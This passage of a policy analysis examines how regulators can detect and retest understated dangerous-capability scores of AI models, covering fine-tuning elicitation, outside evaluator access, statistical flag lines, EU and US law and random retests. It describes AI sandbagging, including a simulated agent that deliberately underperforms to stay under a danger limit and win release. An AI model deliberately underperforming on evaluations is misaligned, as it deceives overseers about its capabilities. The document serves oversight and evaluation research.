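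The more useful result is that fine-tuning (training an existing model a little further) on a single correct demonstration restored each sandbagger's full performance. The demonstration had to come from the test on which that model was underperforming, since fine-tuning on other tests, or training the model to stop refusing, didn't reliably work. A regulator who wants to retest a virology score this way therefore needs at least one correct virology answer in the right format. The detecting team could use up to 16 demonstrations written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. If the flagged model is the strongest one available, human experts would have to write the demonstrations.

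Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than fine-tuning, but it seems to be enough only for some tasks. *The Elicitation Game* tested elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities. Prompting brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but on a code-writing task only fine-tuning worked for the study's most resistant model. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible. A regulator should be wary of a retest that only changed the prompts when the flagged score comes from a practical cyber test.

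Fine-tuning sometimes raised the benign models' scores too, so a tester should give comparison models the same fine-tuning. Suppose five ordinary models of similar ability gain 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the flagged model gains 18. Based on those five, another ordinary model should gain more than about 11 points only 5% of the time and more than 18 points less than 1% of the time, so something specific to the flagged model was probably holding its score down.

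If the regulator only wants to know what the flagged model can do, the whole 18-point gain counts, unless the fine-tuning taught the model something new. Fine-tuning on thousands of demonstrations might teach a model virology, though a single demonstration is unlikely to.

### What a higher score proves

If a model completes an attack in a retest, it has the ability to do so, whatever the developer reported. A higher score on retesting is therefore much stronger evidence that the report understated the model's ability than any gap between the reported and expected scores. This holds only if the gain is larger than the noise between runs and the model didn't cheat or learn leaked answers. A retest that finds no gain is weaker evidence that the reported score was accurate, because the retest may also have failed to bring out the model's full ability.

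The tester must also use the same model that the report evaluated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each online service's answers to 500 questions with answers they had collected earlier, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. But one service's answers to a truthfulness benchmark changed on 33.6% of questions over two months, when ordinary variation would explain about 2%. A regulator who retests a model through a public service months after the report could easily be measuring a change to the model.

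Even a perfect retest provides little evidence about intent, because correcting a fault raises the score whether the fault was innocent or deliberate. In the earlier example, 20% of scores are understated, and one in 20 of those is understated deliberately. A flawless retest that confirmed a flag would raise the probability of understatement from 78% to 100%, but the probability of deliberate understatement only from about 4% to 5%.

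Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. A developer's records might show that it obtained a higher score and left it out of the report. If the model itself underperformed deliberately, the order of its scores might help show this. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that wants to do dangerous things but will be released only if its total danger score over 50 rounds stays below a limit. Its best strategy is to hold back. With a lenient limit, the simulated agent chose its most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten rounds, then mixed in safer ones. An incompetent agent would have no reason to change its behaviour as it approached the limit. Dyer and colleagues built a statistical test to distinguish the two agents from their scores alone, but tried it only in simulations. Their simulated agent also knows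 the limit and its running total, which a real AI model might not.

### Who can retest now

The follow-up tests need very different levels of access.

| Follow-up | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Answer-pattern test | Marks for each question, for this model and many earlier ones |
| Below-chance test | The number of correct answers on a multiple-choice test |
| Rerun with stronger elicitation | The test, the same model version without safeguards, and a large computing budget |
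| Retest after fine-tuning | All of that, permission to train the model, and at least one correct answer to learn from |

Outside testers have had some of this access for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that independent groups have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams used their own methods to assess cyberattack skills and laboratory planning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access during that period to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. That exercise assessed the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, not the accuracy of dangerous-capability scores.

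Anthropic gave outside evaluators much deeper access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

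METR's first results show that this access can lead to disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

They also show how little outsiders may be able to check. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Redactions should matter less for a retest of one score, since the main result is a number,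 although a developer might still want to keep the elicitation methods private.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of that promise but welcomes the choice of assessors.

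The four organisations work under different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert oversight. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce can request more access and report which requests OpenAI refuses, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

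None of the four has announced plans to retest a biology or cyber score. METR's elicitation experiments and Transluce's right to run some of its own evaluations come closest, but both are meant for studying alignment. SecureBio seems a natural choice to retest Anthropic's biology scores, because it already works with the company as an evaluator and makes virology tests.

Some of the recent push for embedded evaluators aims to catch dangers that arise before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, misses these dangers. To check a published score, however, the final version is usually the right one to test, provided the tester can use it without safeguards and, ideally, fine-tune it.

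Working closely with a developer can also make an outside team's errors more like the developer's own. A team that uses the developer's tools may run the same misconfigured test, and one that relies on the developer's money may be reluctant to look hard for a higher score. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. For a retest, the outside team should at least choose its own prompts, software and computing budget. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this access voluntarily, so a regulator without the legal power to demand a retest would need their consent.

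## Where a regulator could set the flag line

A regulator has to decide how large a shortfall in a score justifies sending a letter or demanding a retest. It can use statistics to work out the false-alarm and miss rates for any flag line, but to choose a line it also has to judge how bad each kind of error is.

### The line with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, in the same unit. The shortfalls of sound scores average zero, those of understated scores average u, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If the base rate is b and the flag line is t points below the prediction, the expected cost per score is

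cost = (1 − b) × F × [1 − Φ(t/σ)] + b × M × Φ((t − u)/σ)

The first term is the cost of false alarms and the second is the cost of misses. Moving the line slightly further from the prediction spares a few sound scores but lets a few understated ones through. The total cost is lowest where the saving and the loss are equal:

(1 − b) × F × φ(t/σ) = b × M × φ((t − u)/σ)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

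t = u/2 + (σ²/u) × ln[(1 − b) × F / (b × M)]

The line starts halfway between the two groups. It moves further from the prediction as sound scores become more common or false alarms more harmful, and closer as misses become more harmful. In the running example, with a standard deviation of 9 points, understatements of 20 points and a base rate of 5%, the formula becomes t = 10 + 4.05 × ln(19 × F/M).

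| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best flag line | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 points | 0.7% | 58% | 75% |
| 10 | 12.6 points | 8% | 21% | 34% |
| 100 | 3.3 points | 36% | 3% | 12% |

Equivalently, the regulator should flag a score when the chance that it is understated exceeds F/(F + M). This threshold is 50% in the first row, 9% in the second and 1% in the third.

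A regulator who picks an error rate by convention is also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In this example, the 5% line at 15.6 points is the best choice only if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. The 1% line, at 22.9 points, makes sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their 10% rate a policy choice, and here it would mean that a miss is about 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

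The best line depends heavily on the base rate and on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and nobody knows either number well. Each tenfold change in the second number moves the line by 9.3 points. The base rate matters just as much. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best line is 19.3 points below the prediction at a base rate of 1% and 6.3 points below at 20%.

For smaller understatements, the formula can give a line that is of little use. If understated scores are only 10 points too low and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best line is 8 points *above* the prediction. The regulator would then flag more than 80% of sound scores, and might as well check every report. If a miss is only as bad as one false alarm, the best line is almost 29 points below the prediction. It would miss 98% of the understatements, so the regulator might as well not check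 at all.

M should also be an average over all misses, including the many that do no harm. If only one understated score in 20 would have changed a model's safeguards, the average miss does a twentieth as much harm as a miss that matters, and the best line moves 12 points further from the prediction.

### What a false alarm costs at each step

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the regulator does next. Answering a written question would take an honest developer perhaps a few days of staff time. The regulator could base its questions on McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, asking how the model did under other testing conditions, whether staff disagreed about the results, and how long they had to interpret them before release. A developer that tested properly should have most of the answers on file.

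Transcripts, the full records of what the model did on each task, are harder to provide. Someone has to remove trade secrets, and a transcript of a successful virology task may be dangerous to share. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which could publicly vouch for the report. A regulator could handle transcripts the same way.

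An independent retest takes up the time of scarce experts on both sides. At least for cyber tests, that time costs more than the computing. AISI reported an average of about $10 per attempt for its large-budget runs, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost about $4,000. The experts are needed to set up the test, obtain a version of the model without safeguards and check for cheating.

Delaying a release is far more expensive. If a model would earn $10 million a day (an invented figure), a two-week delay over a sound score would cost its developer $140 million in postponed or lost sales. Users would also wait longer, and a competitor with a weaker safety record might fill the gap. A delay ends when the developer clears up the doubt, but a public finding that a company understated a dangerous capability is harder to undo, because fewer people will read the correction than read the finding.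 A fine can be repaid, but it also implies fault, which a residual can't establish.

The next table shows the flag lines that follow from these differences. The cost ratios are invented, and the lines are calculated as if the shortfall were the only evidence.

| Step | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability of understatement needed | Flag line | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | 100 | 1% | 3 points | 3% |
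| Transcripts | 30 | 3% | 8 points | 9% |
| Independent retest | 10 | 9% | 13 points | 21% |
| Delayed release | 1 | 50% | 22 points | 58% |
| Public finding | 0.1 | 91% | 31 points | 89% |

A single line would be wrong for most of these steps. Suppose a regulator checks 120 scores a year and uses the 13-point line for everything. It would flag about 14 scores, of which nine would be sound. The regulator could tolerate nine unnecessary retests, but it would soon lose its authority if it imposed that many unnecessary delays. With the 31-point line, it would hardly ever accuse an honest developer, but it wouldn't send a letter about most 20-point understatements.

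The last row of the table also assumes that errors follow a bell curve. With the heavy-tailed errors from the earlier example, the probability that a score is 20 points too low never rises above about 73%, however large the shortfall, so no flag line could justify a public finding. Fines aren't in the table because even a score that is certainly too low could be the result of an honest mistake.

The regulator therefore needs a flag line only for the first steps, which take little effort. It should base later steps on evidence from the earlier ones. In the last section's example, a flag and a good independent retest together raised the probability of understatement to 87%.

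### What the law allows after a flag

EU law has a similar sequence of steps. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission request any information it needs to assess whether a developer is complying. That should cover a written question and probably a request for transcripts. *Article 92* lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, run its own evaluation if that information is insufficient or if it is investigating systemic risks. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work.

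*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, makes this power much more useful for retests. The Commission can ask for model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. So in the EU a thorough retest doesn't depend on the developer's consent. When the Commission appoints experts, it has to consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could complicate hiring METR or Apollo Research, which know these models well partly because they work with the companies.

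Article 93 covers mitigation, restriction, withdrawal and recall, and Article 101 covers fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Step in the EU | What the Commission needs first |
|---|---|
| Request for information | A stated purpose and legal basis |
| Evaluation of the model | Insufficient information, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for mitigation | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
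| Emergency block on release | Urgent risk of serious damage, and a prima facie infringement |
| Fine | Intent or negligence, and a chance for the developer to respond |

A shortfall could help justify the first two steps. It wouldn't be enough for a mitigation request, which requires an evaluation, and it would be weak support for an emergency block. Before a fine, the developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings.

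The Commission has already begun using the first step. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received them. The Commission has so far only threatened to use its strongest measures. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September it could recall models "in extreme cases".

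The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as one way to show compliance, addresses under-elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, strong enough to match what potential misusers could do. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that signatories must have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accepts methods below the state of the art where they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. These standards are demanding, but they cover how developers test and don't specify how many points too low a score may be.

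American regulators have weaker powers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its duties mostly concern documents, and it creates nothing like the EU's power to evaluate a model. *California § 22757.15* (2025), the penalty section, applies to large developers that fail to publish or submit the required documents. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false or misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A score that was honestly reported but badly elicited would often qualify.

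New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes much the same approach as California's law, with published safety plans and incident reports.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls work (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

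None of these laws and commitments appears to set a permitted gap between reported and retested scores or an acceptable false-alarm rate. A regulator that wants either will have to choose it and defend the choice. A company could use the January standards to commit to comparing its scores with predictions and asking its auditor to investigate any large shortfall.

### When staff numbers fix the number of flags

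The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator can follow up every flag. In practice it may have enough staff for only a few retests a year, whatever the ideal error rate. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit with the powers described above had 36 staff shortly before those powers took effect. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But each company can release several models a year with ten scores each, and retesting is only part of the unit's work.

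A regulator in this position can choose which scores to retest without setting a flag line. It can rank the scores by shortfall and retest as many as its staff can handle, starting with the largest shortfall. If scores scatter more widely on some tests than on others, it can divide each shortfall by the test's standard deviation before ranking. The table shows the average result for a regulator that can retest six of 120 scores, if understated scores are 20 points too low.

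| Base rate | Effective flag line | Correct flags out of six | Understated scores not retested | Chance that the sixth flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4 points | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 5% | 18.1 points | 3.5 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 20% | 26.3 points | 5.8 | 18.2 | 93% |

Under the cost formula, the flag line should become more sensitive as understatement becomes more common. With a fixed number of retests, the effective line instead becomes stricter, because there are more understated scores for the same six places. At a base rate of 20%, almost every retest would find an understated score, so the regulator would look very successful while missing three quarters of them.

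The regulator can use the last column to judge whether it has the right number of staff. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a retest is worthwhile whenever the chance of understatement is above 9%. The sixth retest isn't worth doing at a base rate of 1%, but at 20% it is well worth doing, and so are many more. The regulator can't observe the chance of understatement directly, but after a few years it can count how often its lowest-ranked retests found one. If most did, it has a strong case for more staff.

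Ranking by shortfall alone also treats a chemistry quiz and a full network attack as equally important. A better method is to multiply the probability that each score is understated by the harm a miss could do, then retest the scores with the highest products. A bioweapons score with a 20% chance of being understated should come before another score with a 40% chance if missing the bioweapons one could do more than twice as much harm.

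Written questions are less limited by staff numbers, as the Commission's requests to more than 30 companies suggest, but someone still has to read the answers. A regulator that sends 50 letters and properly reads only ten of the replies has in effect chosen a stricter flag line without saying so.

### The argument over a sensitive line

People who want a sensitive line usually argue that a regulator should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, because a false alarm takes up some of a developer's time, while a missed bioweapons capability could lead to deaths. This argument holds only if the first response to a flag takes little time and money and has a reasonable chance of exposing an understated score, and if understatement isn't extremely rare.

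The second of these is the weakest. A developer that under-elicited its model without realising it may answer a question about its methods sincerely without revealing the problem. If letters expose only one understated score in ten, failing to send one does a tenth as much harm, and the best line for sending them moves from 3 points to about 13. The regulator can improve its chances by asking for facts that are hard to gloss over, such as the token budget per attempt or the score with twice as much compute.

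A very sensitive line also no longer distinguishes between reports. With the line at 3.3 points, a sound report with ten independent scores has a 99% chance of at least one flag. The regulator would then do better to ask everyone the question as a standard reporting requirement, which is fairer and needs no statistics. A flag is most useful for steps that are too burdensome to require of everyone but light enough that fairly frequent false alarms are acceptable. Transcripts and retests fit this best.

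A strict line, which flags fewer reports, would spare honest developers some false alarms. A more sensitive line gives companies a reason to publish fewer tests and repeatedly casts suspicion on those whose models really are weak in a dangerous field. If officials learn from experience that nearly all flags are false, they may also stop examining the correct ones closely.

These problems are real, but most depend on what the regulator does after a flag. A private letter doesn't damage a company's reputation, and the regulator can keep a record of innocent explanations it has already checked, so it doesn't investigate the same weakness from scratch each time. It shouldn't lower the developer's baseline automatically, for the reasons given earlier. Alarm fatigue is harder to address. At the 12.6-point line, about two in three flags would be false, and officials would need to expect that from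 the start.

A strict line may also lead developers to treat the absence of a flag as official approval. With the line at 21.9 points, the regulator misses more than half of all 20-point understatements, so it would have to keep explaining that passing means very little.

With 20 earlier models, a line of about 12 or 13 points for letters and transcripts seems the easiest for most regulators to defend. It would produce about 14 flags a year from 120 scores, few enough for officials to read every answer properly. They could then retest the cases where the shortfall was large or the answer was poor. With only five or eight earlier models, the regulator should treat any line as a rough guide and rely more on how the developer describes its testing.

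### Developers who know the line

These error rates assume that developers don't respond to the rule. If the regulator publishes a line of 15.6 points and the predicted score is 73%, any reported score above 57.4% will pass. A developer whose model would score 80% under strong elicitation can then report 58%, an understatement of 22 points, with no risk of a flag. It can do this without falsifying anything, by no longer improving its prompts and tools once the score is high enough to pass.

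The flag does not detect such a developer, but it limits how far the developer can understate a score. The largest understatement that will pass equals the flag line plus however far the model's true score is above its prediction. A model that would have scored 65% can lose only about 7 points before the regulator flags it. The limit averages about 15.6 points across many models, which rules out some very large understatements.

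Honest developers still get false alarms at the usual rate. If half of the understating developers stay just inside the line, precision at a 5% base rate falls from 42% to 27%. If all of them do, every flag is false. A regulator whose retests cleared one developer after another might conclude that reporting was honest, when the understating developers had learned the rule and were avoiding flags.

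The limit also weakens over time if the regulator adds these scores to the calibration set. If four of the 20 earlier scores are exactly at the line, spread evenly across the range of ability, the next developer can report a score about 22 points below the correct prediction without a flag, instead of 15.6. Keeping the calibration set fixed would prevent this, but the curve would become out of date as models improved. Independently retested scores are a better source for updates.

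Strategic reporting strengthens the case for a sensitive line. If a developer aims to stay just inside the line, it understates its score by one point less for each point the regulator tightens the line. The cost formula leaves out this effect because it treats the size of an understatement as fixed.

#### Secret and random lines

One response is to keep the line secret. Defense One (2026) reported that a June directive told US agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for a related purpose, deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Classifying test questions makes sense because they lose their value once developers can train on them. Classification protects a flag line less well, because developers can estimate the line from public scores.

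Keeping the rule secret is also awkward for any regulator that has to justify its actions. In the EU, a request for access to a model must state its purpose and reasons, so each request prompted by a flag would reveal something about the rule. Developers also can't show that the regulator misapplied a rule they can't see.

A random line avoids some of these problems. The regulator announces that, after each report comes out, it will draw a line between 5 and 25 points below the prediction, with every value equally likely. A developer that reports 12 points below the prediction then has a 35% chance of being flagged, and one that reports 15 points below has a 50% chance. Any understatement that leaves the score more than 5 points below the prediction risks a flag.

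This draw would flag about 8% of sound scores, the same as a fixed line at 12.6 points. But it would miss 32% of 20-point understatements by developers who aren't aiming at the line, compared with 21% for the fixed line. The draw is therefore worth using only if a good share of understatement is strategic, and so far nobody has documented a deliberate case. A regulator would also struggle to explain to a developer why its 10-point shortfall led to a demand for transcripts when a rival's 20-point shortfall didn't.

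#### Random retests as a deterrent

Random retests deal with strategic reporting more directly, because staying inside the flag line gives no protection against them. Suppose the regulator retests each score with probability p, and a retest exposes a real understatement with probability d. A developer that weighs only costs and benefits will be deterred if

p × d × penalty > gain from understating

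If six of 120 scores are randomly retested and a retest has a 90% chance of exposing an understated score, the penalty must be more than 22 times the gain to deter understating. The 20 random retests suggested earlier, mainly to measure the base rate, would reduce that to about seven times. A developer that under-elicits on every test takes a larger risk than one that understates a single score, because any retest of its report could expose it.

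A retest alone doesn't prove intent or negligence, so the penalty could be something other than a fine. If a retest finds a material gap, the regulator could publish the corrected score next to the original and retest every dangerous-capability score for that developer's next model. Both measures would also penalize an honest but careless developer, which seems reasonable because an understated score does the same harm whether or not it was deliberate. If the developer has signed the EU Code, a large gap would also raise the question of whether it used the state-of-the-art elicitation it promised.

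EU law may already allow random retests. Article 92 lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert from its scientific panel, which suggests that an alert isn't essential. Being drawn in a lottery may not be a good enough reason to demand access to a model, though, and a developer might challenge the demand. A regulator could reduce the risk of a challenge by announcing the lottery in advance and explaining that it needs random retests to know whether its flags work. In the United States, a company's new external auditor could run the same lottery if its contract gave it enough access.

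Publishing the flag rule does much less harm once random retests are in place, because a developer that aims just inside the line still doesn't know which of its scores the regulator will retest. A regulator that can run only six retests a year could use four on the most suspicious scores and two on scores drawn at random. Two random retests are too few to deter anyone by themselves, since a developer would face less than a 2% chance of exposure on any one score. This is a reason to fund more random retests before working on a cleverer or more secret flag line.
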